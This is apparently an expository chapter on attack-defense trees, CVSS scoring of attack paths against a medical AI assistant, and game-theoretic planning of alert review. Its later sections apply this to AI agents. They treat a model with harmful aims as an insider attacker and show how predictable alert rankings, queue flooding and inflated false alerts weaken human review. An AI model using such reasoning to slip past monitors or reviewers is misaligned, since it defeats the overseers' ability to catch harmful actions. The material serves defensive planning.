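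Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 defenses allow more than a million. The bottom-up algorithm of Copae and colleagues starts from the basic actions and discards bad options on the way up. In the example, the first attack step starts as the pair (0, 10). Its defense starts as two pairs, (0, 0) if it is off and (5, ∞) if it is on. The second number in the defense's pairs is the attacker's cost of overcoming it. The inhibition gate adds the costs, which gives (0, 10) and (5, ∞) for the first route. The second route has (0, 25) and (10, ∞), and the third has only (0, 40).

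The OR gate at the top forms every combination of one pair from each route. For each combination, it adds the defense costs, because the defender pays for every active defense, and takes the smallest attack cost, because the attacker needs only one route. This produces the four rows of the table. The algorithm then drops (10, 10), because (0, 10) has the same attack cost and no defense cost.

The numbers could also represent the skill an attack requires, rather than its cost in money, which may suit an AI agent better. The algorithm would then take the highest requirement at an attacker's AND gate instead of the sum, because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can manage the others. The front in the example would stay the same, because each route is a single step.

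### When routes share a step

The bottom-up algorithm works only if every action feeds into a single gate. Otherwise it counts the shared action more than once. Copae and colleagues show the effect with a tree for stealing money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or through online banking. One phishing attack can provide both the username and the password for online banking, but the bottom-up algorithm charges the attacker for two. The results differ considerably:

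| Defender's budget | Cheapest attack, phishing counted twice | Cheapest attack, phishing counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 20 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 | 150 | 90 |
| 50 | 165 | 140 |

A defender who expects an attacker able to spend 100 would conclude from the middle column that a budget of 30 is enough, when 50 is needed. The defender would also buy the wrong defense first, covering the keypad at the cash machine instead of adding authentication by text message. Neither the faulty calculation nor the correct one includes strong passwords, because they never make the cheapest attack more expensive. Strong passwords might still help against an attacker who is bad at phishing, but a tree with a single set of costs does not represent such an attacker.

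The correct figures come from a *binary decision diagram*, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about which actions the players take. Each path ends in 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Phishing appears at most once on any path, so its cost is counted at most once. All questions about defenses come first, because the attacker sees the defenses before choosing an attack.

The algorithm works backward from the ends of the paths. At a question about an attack step, it compares the cost of skipping the step with the cost of taking it and keeps the lower one. At a question about a defense, it keeps the options from both answers, adds the cost of the defense to those in which it is active, and discards any option that another one beats.

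Copae and colleagues tested the speed of both methods on randomly generated trees, because companies rarely publish large real ones. On a desktop computer, checking every combination took close to 10,000 seconds for some trees with fewer than 50 nodes. For trees of 300 to 325 nodes, the decision-diagram method took roughly 1,000 seconds, and the bottom-up method about a thousandth of a second. Either method is fast enough for planning, since real attack trees have a few dozen to several hundred nodes. Neither is guaranteed to be fast on every tree, however, because in the worst case each added defense doubles the size of the front. The tests measured only computing time, not whether the recommended defenses would stop real attackers.

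### Misjudging what the attacker can spend

To choose a point on the front, the defender has to estimate what the attacker can afford. In the example with three routes, the answer changes in steps:

| Attacker can spend | Defender needs to spend |
|---|---|
| Less than 10 | 0 |
| 10 to just under 25 | 5 |
| 25 to just under 40 | 15 |
| 40 or more | No available defense is enough |

A defender who thinks the attacker can spend 20 should buy the first defense for 5. This plan still works if the attacker can actually spend 24. If the attacker can spend 30, they can afford the second route and the attack succeeds, so the defender should have spent 15.

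An estimation error matters only if it crosses a step. Estimating 11 when the truth is 24 does no harm, although the estimate is off by more than half. Estimating 24 when the truth is 25 makes the defense fail completely. If a successful attack does 100 units of damage, the defender loses 105, including the 5 spent on defense, when spending 15 would have prevented the damage.

Overestimating the attacker's budget usually loses less than underestimating it. A defender who plans for a budget of 30 and faces an attacker with 20 wastes 10 units. If a successful attack does 100 units of damage, the extra 10 is worth spending when there is more than a 10% chance that the attacker can afford the second route but not the third. If the attacker can afford the third, both defenses are useless, and the defender needs a new one or a way to reduce the damage.

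The jumps arise because each defense blocks its route completely and each attack step is certain to succeed. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) drops both assumptions. The defender divides a fixed amount of delay among security controls, and each attempt to break a control succeeds only with some probability. The attacker's expected gain shrinks as the attack takes longer. This gain changes gradually as the defender shifts delay from one control to another, so a small error in the allocation has only a small effect.

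An attacker in this model can also change course after a failure, which the Twente model leaves out. Tan and colleagues describe a choice between a slow control that is certain to give way after 2.5 units of time and a quick one that takes 1 unit and leads to 20 more controls. Each of the 20 takes 0.1 units and allows a single attempt with a 10% chance of success. Each route through the quick control looks poor on its own, so an attacker who commits to one route in advance picks the slow control and has an expected gain of 0.08. An attacker who goes through the quick control and tries the 20 in turn has an expected gain of 0.18. A defender who assumes that attackers commit to one route would underestimate the second attacker's expected gain by more than half.

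### Missing branches and guessed numbers

A tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Schneier advises analysts to pass the tree to colleagues and repeat the process, possibly for months, and admits that they may still forget an attack. The effect of an omission depends on the cost of the forgotten route. If the example omits a fourth route that costs 50 and that no defense blocks, the front is still correct, because the attacker always has a cheaper route. If the missing route costs 12, the true front contains only (0, 10) and (5, 12). A defender who spends 15 and expects to stop any attacker with less than 40 can then be attacked by anyone with 12.

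*Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) calls reliance on manual or semi-automatic construction a serious shortcoming. Its method automatically generates a graph of possible attacks on a network. This should reduce oversights, but a generator can still miss an attack if its description of the network or list of weaknesses is incomplete.

The costs are uncertain too. Misjudging the cost of a route can do as much damage as misjudging the attacker's budget, because the outcome depends on which of the two is larger. If the second route costs 19 rather than the estimated 25, an attacker with a budget of 20 gets through even though the defender judged the budget correctly.

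Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, found that broad attacks are easier in practice to put numbers on than small, concrete steps, contrary to what analysts often assume. For example, a bank may know how often criminals copy cards at its cash machines but not how often they use one particular technique. Their method accepts figures for the middle of the tree, as well as comparisons such as "copying cards is more common than attacking cardholders". A program then looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. If none exist, it can identify a smallest set of conflicting conditions or calculate the closest fit.

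Other researchers keep the uncertainty in the result. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) replaces each exact value with a range and rates how plausible the values within it are. *QuADTool* (2024), a program for building and analyzing attack-defense trees, calculates how far errors in the basic values could shift the final one. Such ranges are most useful near a step. Against an attacker with a budget of 20, the cheaper plan is safe if the second route costs between 22 and 28, but it might fail if the range is 19 to 31.

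### Defenses that stay in place

In the Twente model, a defense is either on or off and the attacker knows which, so the model has no equivalent of the randomized patrols at Los Angeles airport. This is realistic for many safeguards, as the stolen server illustrates. Suppose the company can afford only one measure. If it installs the security door, the thieves do better with keys, and if it installs the lock, they do better by breaking in. With the returns that Bistarelli and colleagues calculate, the equilibrium is to choose at random, with a probability of about 27% for the door and about 73% for the lock. But the company will install only one, and thieves can see which by looking at the entrance.

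Randomizing helps only if the result of the draw stays hidden. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers who see where the sensors are with attackers who know only the probabilities. In one of its examples, two routes lead to two different targets, and the defender has one sensor, which detects every attack on its route. If an attack is undetected, the attacker gains 3 and the defender loses 1. If it is detected, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. An attacker who can see the sensor, even if it was placed at random, takes only the other route, and the defender loses 1. If the defender places the sensor by a hidden coin toss, each route has an expected gain of 1 for the attacker, who therefore attacks both targets. The sensor detects one of the two attacks, so the defender breaks even.

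A sandbox around an AI agent is more like the door, because it stays where engineers build it and an agent working inside can notice what it can't reach. Human review is more like the sensor. Reviewers can choose at random which changes to read, so an agent could know how often they check without knowing whether they will check its next change. A company could therefore use a tree to decide which sandboxes to build, and coverage probabilities to divide its reviewers' time.

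## A medical AI assistant: scoring attack paths and comparing defenses

An analyst using an attack-defense tree has to assign a number to every attack step, but there are few recorded attacks on AI agents to base those numbers on. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) takes them from ordinary software security. It presents trees for a medical AI assistant, rates each step with a scoring system that companies use to decide which software flaws to fix first, and compares four ways of defending the assistant. The attackers it considers are people, mostly outsiders. If the attacker is the model itself, some of the best-scoring defenses may no longer help.

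### The assistant and the attackers' goals

The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application receives each question, and a healthcare platform supplies the patient's records. An *orchestrator*, the agent scaffold, plans the work and calls outside tools such as translators and medical databases. It passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer.

Nagaraja and Bahsi draw one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to the records. Together the trees have 15 main branches.

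Each attack path has three parts. *Preconditions* are what must already have gone wrong, such as the theft of a clinician's login. *Execution* is the attack itself, such as a *prompt injection*, in which the attacker feeds the model text that it follows as instructions. *Impact* is the damage, such as a wrong dose. A stronger login makes the preconditions harder to meet, filters on incoming text make execution harder, and narrower access to records limits the damage.

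### Scoring a single step

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with the formula

*E* = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

| Factor | What it measures | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
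| PR, privileges required | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether another person has to do something | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |

FIRST, the US nonprofit that manages CVSS, publishes the weights. A higher *E* means an easier attack, and the possible values run from about 0.12 to 3.89.

Suppose an attacker takes over a clinician's account across a network. The attack has low complexity, needs low privileges and requires no action by anyone else, so

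*E* = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84.

If the hospital makes login sessions expire quickly, the attacker has less time to act. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat this as high complexity, so the third number drops from 0.77 to 0.44 and *E* falls to about 1.62.

FIRST's experts sorted real flaws into severity groups and then adjusted the formula to match the groups, so *E* is not a probability. A fall in *E* from 2.84 to 1.62 means the step has become harder, but not that attackers will succeed 43% less often.

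The ratings also involve a lot of judgment. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi reuse the published rating of a matching software flaw or, if nothing matches, adapt the rating of a similar one. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 196 professional CVSS users whose ratings differed from one person to another, and even for the same person over time. It also cites an analysis of about 132,000 flaws that found no clear relationship between severity and the likelihood of attack, although severity includes damage as well as *E*. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) warns against using CVSS alone to assess risk.

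CVSS can miss dangers specific to agents. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examines add-on "skills" for AI agents and gives examples of data exposure and supply-chain risk that score only 1.84 and 2.30 out of 10 under CVSS. These examples look suspicious once the assessment considers what an agent could do with them. AIVSS, a newer system, averages the CVSS score with a score for agent-specific risks, but averaging can make a serious threat look milder. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, one threat scores 8.9 under CVSS but only 6.3 under AIVSS.

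### From steps to a path

Nagaraja and Bahsi take the highest *E* among alternative steps and the lowest *E* among steps that the attacker must complete together, including preconditions followed by execution.

For prompt injection, the attacker first needs some control over what reaches the model. There are five ways to get it:

| Precondition | *E* |
|---|---|
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 |
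| Take over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Misuse one's own account | 2.84 |
| Intercept web traffic | 2.22 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 |

The injection scores 3.89, the highest value, so the whole path also scores 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi add impact only once, at the end of the path. A severe loss of integrity adds 3.60, which gives a rounded total of 7.5 out of 10.

With no defenses, 13 of the 15 branches have the maximum *E* of 3.89, so the scores are almost no help in choosing which branch to defend first. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering and put more weight on how each score changes when they add defenses.

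Taking the lowest score for joint steps is also debatable. In an example from FIRST's guide, an outsider exploits one flaw (*E* = 2.84) and gains the access needed to exploit a second (*E* = 1.83). The minimum rule scores the chain at 1.83. FIRST's guidance allows 2.84, because the second flaw scores lower for requiring access that the attacker has already gained through the first.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies risk scores along a path. If three independent steps each succeed 64% of the time, multiplication gives the path a 26% chance of success. The minimum rule would give 64%, the same as for a single step.

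### Four ways to defend the assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi give each defense a cost level from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), based on engineering work, infrastructure, operations and inconvenience to users. They report results for two attack paths, both aimed at interfering with medical procedures. The paths are prompt injection and *orchestration errors*, in which an attacker manipulates the tasks or data that the orchestrator handles.

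| What the defender hardens | Prompt injection: *E* | Cost level | Orchestration errors: *E* | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 | – | 3.89 | – |
| Main preconditions | 2.84 | 3 | 2.84 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 1.62 | 2–3 | 1.62 | 3–4 |
| Execution only | 2.22 | 1–3 | 1.62 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions and execution | 1.62 | 2–4 | 1.62 | 3–4 |

One defense against prompt injection hardens the main precondition by tying each session to a known device. A second adds stronger logins, shorter sessions, narrower permissions and better-protected connections. A third hardens execution by cleaning up incoming text and separating it from instructions. The last combines the hardened preconditions with human approval of high-impact actions.

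The execution controls for orchestration errors allow only approved tasks in an approved order and check the data passed between steps. They lower *E* as much as hardening all the preconditions does.

The largest reduction on either path, from 3.89 to 1.62 (58%), lowers the total CVSS score from 7.5 to 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi give no reductions for leaking records or blocking access. Hardening these two paths would not lower the overall score even for the goal of interfering with medical procedures, because the attacker needs only one path, and poor session handling and tampering with the model still offer paths that score 3.89.

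Once the defender has hardened all the preconditions, human approval does not lower the prompt-injection score any further, because those measures already limit the path to 1.62. If the defender had hardened only execution, approval would have lowered *E* from 2.22 to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend approval as a last resort for high-impact actions, but they rate its cost at level 4 because it needs staff all the time.

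The cost levels cannot show which option gives the most protection for the money. Tying sessions to a device is one control at level 3, while hardening all the preconditions takes six at levels 2 and 3. The table gives the range of levels instead of a total, so the six look no more expensive than the one. Adding the levels would not help, because they only rank the controls by cost. A company would need actual costs to draw a Pareto front like those for the earlier trees.

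### Shared choke points

A *choke point* is a step that many attack paths share, so one defense there might block several of them. Nagaraja and Bahsi identify authentication boundaries, the orchestrator's logic and the connections to outside tools as choke points. Weak authentication of some kind is a precondition in 10 of the 15 branches, including all seven branches for blocking access.

But attackers can often bypass these points. In the tree for blocking access, weak authentication is one of five alternative preconditions. It and input channels that accept unlimited requests both score 3.89, so fixing authentication alone leaves the preconditions' overall score at 3.89. Fixing both lowers it to 2.84, the score for missing rate limits and unchecked input.

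Counting the paths a defense touches is therefore a poor way to choose one. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of how well language models choose cyber defenses, includes a simple strategy that picks the controls appearing on the most attack steps, regardless of how well they work. On seven attack graphs, an optimized Stackelberg defense consistently had the lowest risk, partly because the study measures risk with the same numbers that the optimizer uses.

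### Hardening one route while another stays open

Nagaraja and Bahsi use an unusual rule to set the complexity of the execution step. Unless the defender hardens execution directly, they assign it whichever complexity, low or high, is more common among its preconditions, and choose high in a tie. They reason that an attacker with a stable foothold will find the next step easier than one with a fragile foothold.

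Suppose an attacker can reach the model by either of two routes, both with low complexity. The execution step works over the network, needs low privileges and requires no user action, so it scores 2.84. If the defender raises the complexity of one route to high, the routes are tied between high and low, and the rule treats execution as highly complex. Its score falls to 1.62, even though the attacker can still use the other, unchanged route.

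Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative. In risk assessment, a conservative assumption normally overstates the danger, but this one understates it.

The same thing can happen with the five prompt-injection preconditions. Suppose the hospital buys two controls at cost level 2, short-lived sessions and software that detects attacks on users' computers. Three of the five preconditions now have high complexity, so the execution score falls from 3.89 to 2.22, which lowers the path's score. But these controls don't hinder someone misusing their own account, so that path should still score 2.84.

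The rule can lower a path's score when the attacker gains options. Four of the original preconditions have low complexity and one has high complexity. If an analyst finds three more routes, all with high complexity, the two levels tie at four each and the score falls from 3.89 to 2.22.

A safer method would score each precondition together with the execution step it leads to, then take the highest result. All eight defended scores in the table stay the same under this method, so the majority rule does not distort them, but it could mislead a company that hardens only some of the routes.

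### If the model is the attacker

The usual lists of attackers leave out a model with unintended aims, which, unlike an outsider, is already inside the system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) places attackers outside the system, among its users or in its supply chain. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), a companion study of the same medical assistant, divides the system into eight zones and assumes that data flows within each zone are safe. It reserves the lowest likelihood rating, "Rare", for attacks that need insider access or unusual conditions, but such access may be routine for a model inside the system.

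CVSS has a similar bias. An otherwise easy attack that needs local access and administrator rights has an *E* of only 0.80. If an agent already works on that machine as an administrator, it meets both requirements. With both factors set to their easiest values, the same attack scores 3.89.

The ranking of the defenses changes too. The table below recalculates the orchestration path for a model that already has a valid identity in the system. It assumes the model meets all the preconditions and the execution controls work by raising complexity and requiring low privileges, which the model has.

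| What the defender hardens | *E* for an outsider | *E* for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Main preconditions | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| All preconditions | 1.62 | 3.89 |
| Execution only | 1.62 | 2.22 |
| All preconditions and execution | 1.62 | 2.22 |

Hardening the preconditions is among the best options against an outsider but does nothing here. This result probably overstates the difference, because some of those controls, such as limits on who can write to shared memory, would also restrict the model. Execution controls still help because they limit which tasks can run, no matter who requests them.

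If the model already has harmful aims, the prompt-injection path doesn't require anyone to inject anything, so cleaning up incoming text would not help. Human approval would still apply to the model's actions. That approval alone lowers *E* from 3.89 to 2.84.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to this one, in which a business uses OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. The agent also answers customers' emails, so any customer can send it a malicious one at any time. Without a sandbox, the risk of leaked customer data is rated 9, the highest score. A sandbox without network access leaves the rating at 9, because the agent's messaging tools run outside it. Restricting whom the agent can email and cleaning its outgoing messages lowers the rating to 3.

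Van hamme and colleagues use the same maximum and minimum rules, and warn that these may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They also include accidents, such as a faulty database command, written in response to a routine request, that could corrupt customers' bookings. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers that risk from 6 to 3. This protection does not depend on why the agent issued the command, so it would also work against a hostile model.

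### Why monitoring does not lower the score

Logging, alerts and later audits leave *E* unchanged. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that these measures help a defender respond sooner and limit the damage, but do not make it harder for a single attack to succeed, so they treat monitoring as a useful addition that the score does not measure. CVSS has optional adjustments for a company's own protections, but these change only the existing factors and the importance of the assets, and none of them represents the probability of detection.

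If a company chose safeguards by how much they lowered *E*, it would spend nothing on monitoring. Suppose a live monitor checks every action and stops 90% of harmful ones. *E* would still be 3.89. An analyst could count the monitor as raising attack complexity, which would lower *E* to 2.22, but *E* would be the same for a monitor that stopped only 20%.

Human approval has the same problem. It changes the user-interaction factor from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers the step's score by 27%. The reduction is the same whether reviewers catch nearly every harmful action or approve everything they see.

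This omission matters more when the model is the attacker, because defenses meant to keep attackers out no longer help much and the company has to rely more on detecting harmful actions inside its systems. CVSS rates a single successful attack, but an agent may need many harmful actions to reach its goal, and the company can shut it down after detecting one. If each harmful action has an independent 20% chance of being caught through an alert, the chance that ten all go unnoticed is about 11%. That chance is higher if the monitor keeps missing the same kind of action, or if nobody reads the alerts.

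## Security alerts: deciding which ones people should review

An alert does not stop an attack until someone acts on it, and monitors usually raise far more alerts than people have time to read. Security teams faced this problem on computer networks long before AI agents. Some researchers model it as a game in which the defender chooses which alerts to read, and the attacker chooses the attack whose alerts the defender is least likely to read.

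### Why most alerts are false

Harmful events are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that flags 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones raises 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operations center, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

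People cannot review every security alert. According to *SherAgent* (2026), analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert, so one person can handle 24 to 48 in an eight-hour shift. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the patient-record system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center raised more than 30,000 alerts on a typical workday. At ten minutes each, investigating one day's alerts would take more than 5,000 hours.

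Automated filters can reduce the number of alerts that people must review. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company and sends suspicious sessions to people after two automated stages. Analysts judged 34% of those sessions to be true alerts and 49% to be false. The other 17% were real security events without malicious intent, such as authorized penetration tests. Many false alerts came from sessions in which an agent analyzed a large codebase, which is ordinary work for a coding agent. These percentages cover only the sessions that reached a person, so they don't measure how many harmful sessions the filters dropped.

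Teams can also rewrite a detection rule to ignore a recurring false alarm. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate in rule sets and tend to stay. Each one saves time reading alerts but may leave a permanent gap in detection.

### How an attacker exploits a fixed ranking

A simple way to choose among the remaining alerts is to rank them by severity and read from the top until time runs out. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) tested a ranking that also considers how many alerts a machine has raised recently, how varied and rare they are, and whether they recur on a schedule. On eight sets of recorded alerts, this ranking placed a random true alert above a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. But the attackers in those recordings could not respond to the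 ranking.

Suppose a company receives 40 false alerts about data theft and 20 about policy breaches each day. A data theft would do the company 12 units of damage, and a policy breach would do 6. An attack adds one alert of its own type, which is small enough to ignore in the arithmetic. Reviewers can read 30 alerts a day and stop any attack whose alert they read.

If the reviewers rank by severity, they read 30 data-theft alerts and no policy alerts. An attacker who knows this commits a policy breach and always succeeds, for a loss of 6. If the reviewers instead read *x* data-theft alerts, chosen at random, and spend the rest of their time on policy alerts, the expected losses are

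12(1 − *x*/40) for data theft and 6(1 − (30 − *x*)/20) for a policy breach.

These are equal when *x* = 25, and the expected loss is then 4.5 whichever attack the attacker chooses. This is the equalizing rule from the airport patrols, where coverage is now the share of alerts that people read.

Ranking alerts by severity works when reviewers have time for 20 or fewer, because they should then spend all of it on data theft alerts. If they have time for more, an attacker can exploit the ranking.

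The number of false alerts also varies from day to day. On a busy day with 60 data-theft alerts, reading 25 of them leaves an expected loss of 7, and using all 30 reads on data theft reduces it to 6. A good plan therefore depends on the day's alert counts, and an attacker who can see those counts will wait for a busy day.

### Auditing access to medical records

Yan and colleagues built a game of this kind for hospital privacy officers, who look for employees opening patients' records without a good reason. Certain connections between the employee and the patient trigger an alert, such as sharing a last name, working in the same department or living near each other.

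The auditor commits to a reading limit for each alert type and a probability for each possible order of the types. Each day, the auditor draws an order using these probabilities, reads alerts of the first type up to its limit, then moves to the next type, and so on until the budget runs out. Without limits, a type with many alerts could use up the whole budget if it came first. Potential attackers know the limits and probabilities, but they choose whether and what to attack before they know the day's order or the number of false alerts. Each attacks the record with the best expected payoff, or does nothing. The chance of catching an attack is the average share of alerts of its type that the auditor reads.

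In a small artificial case with four alert types and time to review six alerts, the best plan is to review at most two of each type and choose randomly among four review orders, using none more than a third of the time. Larger cases have too many combinations of limits to check, so Yan and colleagues start with generous limits and gradually shrink them. In the small case, this search came within about 1% of the best result on average after checking roughly 2.5% of the possible combinations.

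The main test sampled 50 employees and 50 patients from 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's 2017 access logs. A second test used 1,000 credit-card applications. In both, the game's plan lost less than three alternatives: random orders with the game's limits, random limits with the best orders for them, and a fixed order that began with the most damaging alert type. The fixed order performed very poorly because attackers could predict it.

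In the hospital test, the auditor's loss fell to zero once there was time to review 90 alerts, about a fifth of the daily average in the model. All the potential attackers gave up at that point, partly because of the penalty the model assigns for being caught. The researchers chose the penalty and the other payoffs themselves, and they acknowledge that they don't know how sensitive the comparison is to those numbers. They also treat each attack as a single, instantaneous event.

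### Adding one policy at a time

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, extend the game over many half-hour periods. In each period, the attacker sees how many unread alerts of each type are waiting and then launches attacks within a budget. The attacks add their own alerts. The defender sees only the totals and decides how many alerts of each type to read. An attack fails if the reviewers read even one of its alerts. As in the patrol games, the attacker knows the probabilities of the defender's choices but not which choice the defender has made in the current period.

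If an attack adds *s* alerts to a type and reviewers read *r* of the resulting total *N* at random, the probability that they miss all *s* is about (1 − *r*/*N*)^*s* when *s* is small. One attack in the study adds 4 alerts to a type with 1,600 false ones on average. If reviewers read 400 alerts of that type, they miss all 4 about 32% of the time. A password-guessing attack adds 1,230 alerts to about 7,200 false ones, so reading 10 alerts of that type catches it almost 80% of the time. A good plan therefore needs little reading time for attacks that raise many alerts.

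A *policy* here is a rule that turns what a player can see into an action. There are far too many policies to list in a table, so Tong and colleagues use the *double-oracle* method, which starts with a tiny game and enlarges it:

1. Give each side one simple policy, such as dividing its budget evenly.
2. Estimate the result of every pairing of the policies found so far, and solve this small game for each side's equilibrium mixed strategy.
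3. Hold the defender's mixed strategy fixed and search for the attacker's best reply, including policies not yet in the game. Then search for the defender's best reply to the attacker's mixed strategy.
4. If either reply does better than that side's current strategy, add it to the game and return to step 2. If neither side gains, stop.

The two searches in step 3 are the "oracles". If they always find the best reply, the final strategies are an equilibrium of the full game, even if many of the full game's policies were never added to the small game.

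The earlier example with one reviewer and two targets illustrates the method. At first, the company can only guard the repository and the attacker can only strike it. The attacker's best reply is to strike the training data, for a loss of 12, so the method adds that option to the game. The attacker now always strikes the training data, so the company's best reply is to guard it. With that option added too, the solution is for the company to guard the repository a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of 3. Neither side can improve on this, so the method stops. This small game ends up including every option, but a large game may need only a few.

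Tong and colleagues find the replies in the alert game through *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. The method stopped in fewer than 15 rounds, and usually in fewer than 10. But a trained network can miss the best reply, so stopping shows only that neither side's search found an improvement. *SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) used a different learning algorithm in the same game and reduced the defender's loss by up to 30%, which suggests that the 2019 policies were some way from optimal.

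### How the learned policy performed

The first test used recorded network traffic and Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector. The recordings covered normal activity on only ten desktop computers, so Tong and colleagues multiplied the false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network. This gave about 92,000 false alerts per half hour, of which the defender could read 500 to 1,500. The attacker could choose among seven attacks.

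The learned policy lost about half as much as dividing the reading time evenly. Following Suricata's built-in priorities lost much more than either, because the two top-priority alert types averaged 48,100 false alerts per half hour and reviewers would never get past them. They would read no alerts from four of the seven attacks, which trigger only lower-priority types.

In a second test, on credit-card fraud, the learned policy typically lost at least 25% less than the alternatives, which included the method of Yan and colleagues. That method sometimes did worse than an even division because it plans for only one period. It beat the learned policy by 8% to 13% against a crude attacker who chose attacks by their immediate damage, but a more careful attacker could exploit it. Misjudging the attacker's budget raised the learned policy's loss by about 5% in the intrusion test and by less than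 10% in the fraud test.

These results come from simulations, and the intrusion test uses CVSS scores as losses, which have the weaknesses described for the medical assistant. Tong and colleagues removed one attack that triggered no alerts, because no plan for reading alerts could catch it, so the results measure how well reviewers use the alerts they get but not how much the monitor misses.

### When the attacker floods the queue

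An attacker can also send false alerts to overwhelm the reviewers. In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) studied this threat with the US Army Research Laboratory, where a center was considering a program to manage its alert queue. An average of 1,919 alerts arrived each hour, and the regular analysts could inspect 1,920. The program decided when to call in extra help, which could inspect up to 28,800 more alerts over two weeks. The center wanted to keep the average wait below four hours, which corresponds to a backlog of 4,350 alerts.

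The program had been trained with reinforcement learning against random surges. Shah and colleagues trained an attacker to defeat it. The attacker could see the backlog and the program's remaining budget, and chose when to send extra alerts. The table gives the results of 500 simulated runs for each attacker.

| Attacker's extra alerts | Longest average wait | Share of hours with waits over four hours |
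|---|---|---|
| 28,800, with a daily limit | Under 2 hours | 0% |
| 28,800, at any time | Under 3 hours | 0% |
| 31,680, with a daily limit | Over 4 hours | 22% |

Increasing the attacker's budget by only 10% made the defense fail. Shah and colleagues prove that any defense depends on how the two budgets compare. If the attacker has no more extra alerts than the defender has extra inspections, a simple rule keeps the backlog under control with high probability. The defender sets a limit and, whenever the backlog exceeds it, calls in just enough inspections to remove the excess. If the attacker has over 4,800 more alerts than the defender has extra inspections, no policy can reliably prevent a backlog close to the four-hour limit.

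Regular staff can barely keep up with regular alerts, so nearly every extra alert requires an extra inspection. An attacker who sends 2,400 alerts an hour for 14 hours sends 33,600. Even if the defender uses all 28,800 extra inspections, 4,800 alerts remain, and the regular analysts probably have time for only about 600 of them. The proof doesn't cover the range between equal budgets and an excess of 4,800, but the attacker with 10% more alerts was in that range and still succeeded against the program.

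The proof also assumes that analysts work at a constant speed, every alert takes equally long to inspect, and both sides act in batches of 60 alerts. Analysts did have to be on call for at least 15 minutes, enough for 60 inspections, but attackers could send smaller batches. An attacker who sent batches of 30 made the program waste its extra inspections, and waits exceeded four hours 12% of the time. Shah and colleagues then retrained the program against this attacker, as in the double-oracle method. After that, waits stayed under two hours 95% of the time, and they found no harmful attack in further searches.

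### Reviewing an agent's actions

Much of this approach could apply to a company's own AI agents. Each kind of flag that monitors raise at each target would be an alert type, and the reviewers' time would be the budget. The company could estimate false-alert rates from its logs and randomly choose which flags of each type to review. It could also train a simulated attacker against its review plan, as Shah and colleagues did, before relying on the plan.

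Human review of flags catches a harmful action only if the monitor flags it, somebody reads the flag, and that person recognizes the harm. If these steps have probabilities of 90%, 25% and 80%, the chance of catching the action is 18%. A perfect monitor would raise this to only 20%, while reading twice as many flags would raise it to 36%.

However, the evidence comes from conventional security data, and none of the three studies involved an AI agent. Even for ordinary networks, Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share of the 87 main studies in their survey had evidence from working operations centers. The games also assume that reading an alert in time stops the attack, which may not hold if review is slow. Tong and colleagues' game may overstate the risk from agents in one respect, because it lets an attacker try again after being caught.

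A more serious difference is that Yan and Tong assume the attacker cannot change the number of false alerts, whereas an agent may produce many of them through its own work. In the example with two alert types, suppose an agent's harmless activity doubles the false data-theft alerts from 40 to 80. The company's best plan is then to read only data-theft alerts, and its expected loss rises from 4.5 to 7.5. The increase need not be deliberate, since a new task or more copies of the agent could have the same effect.

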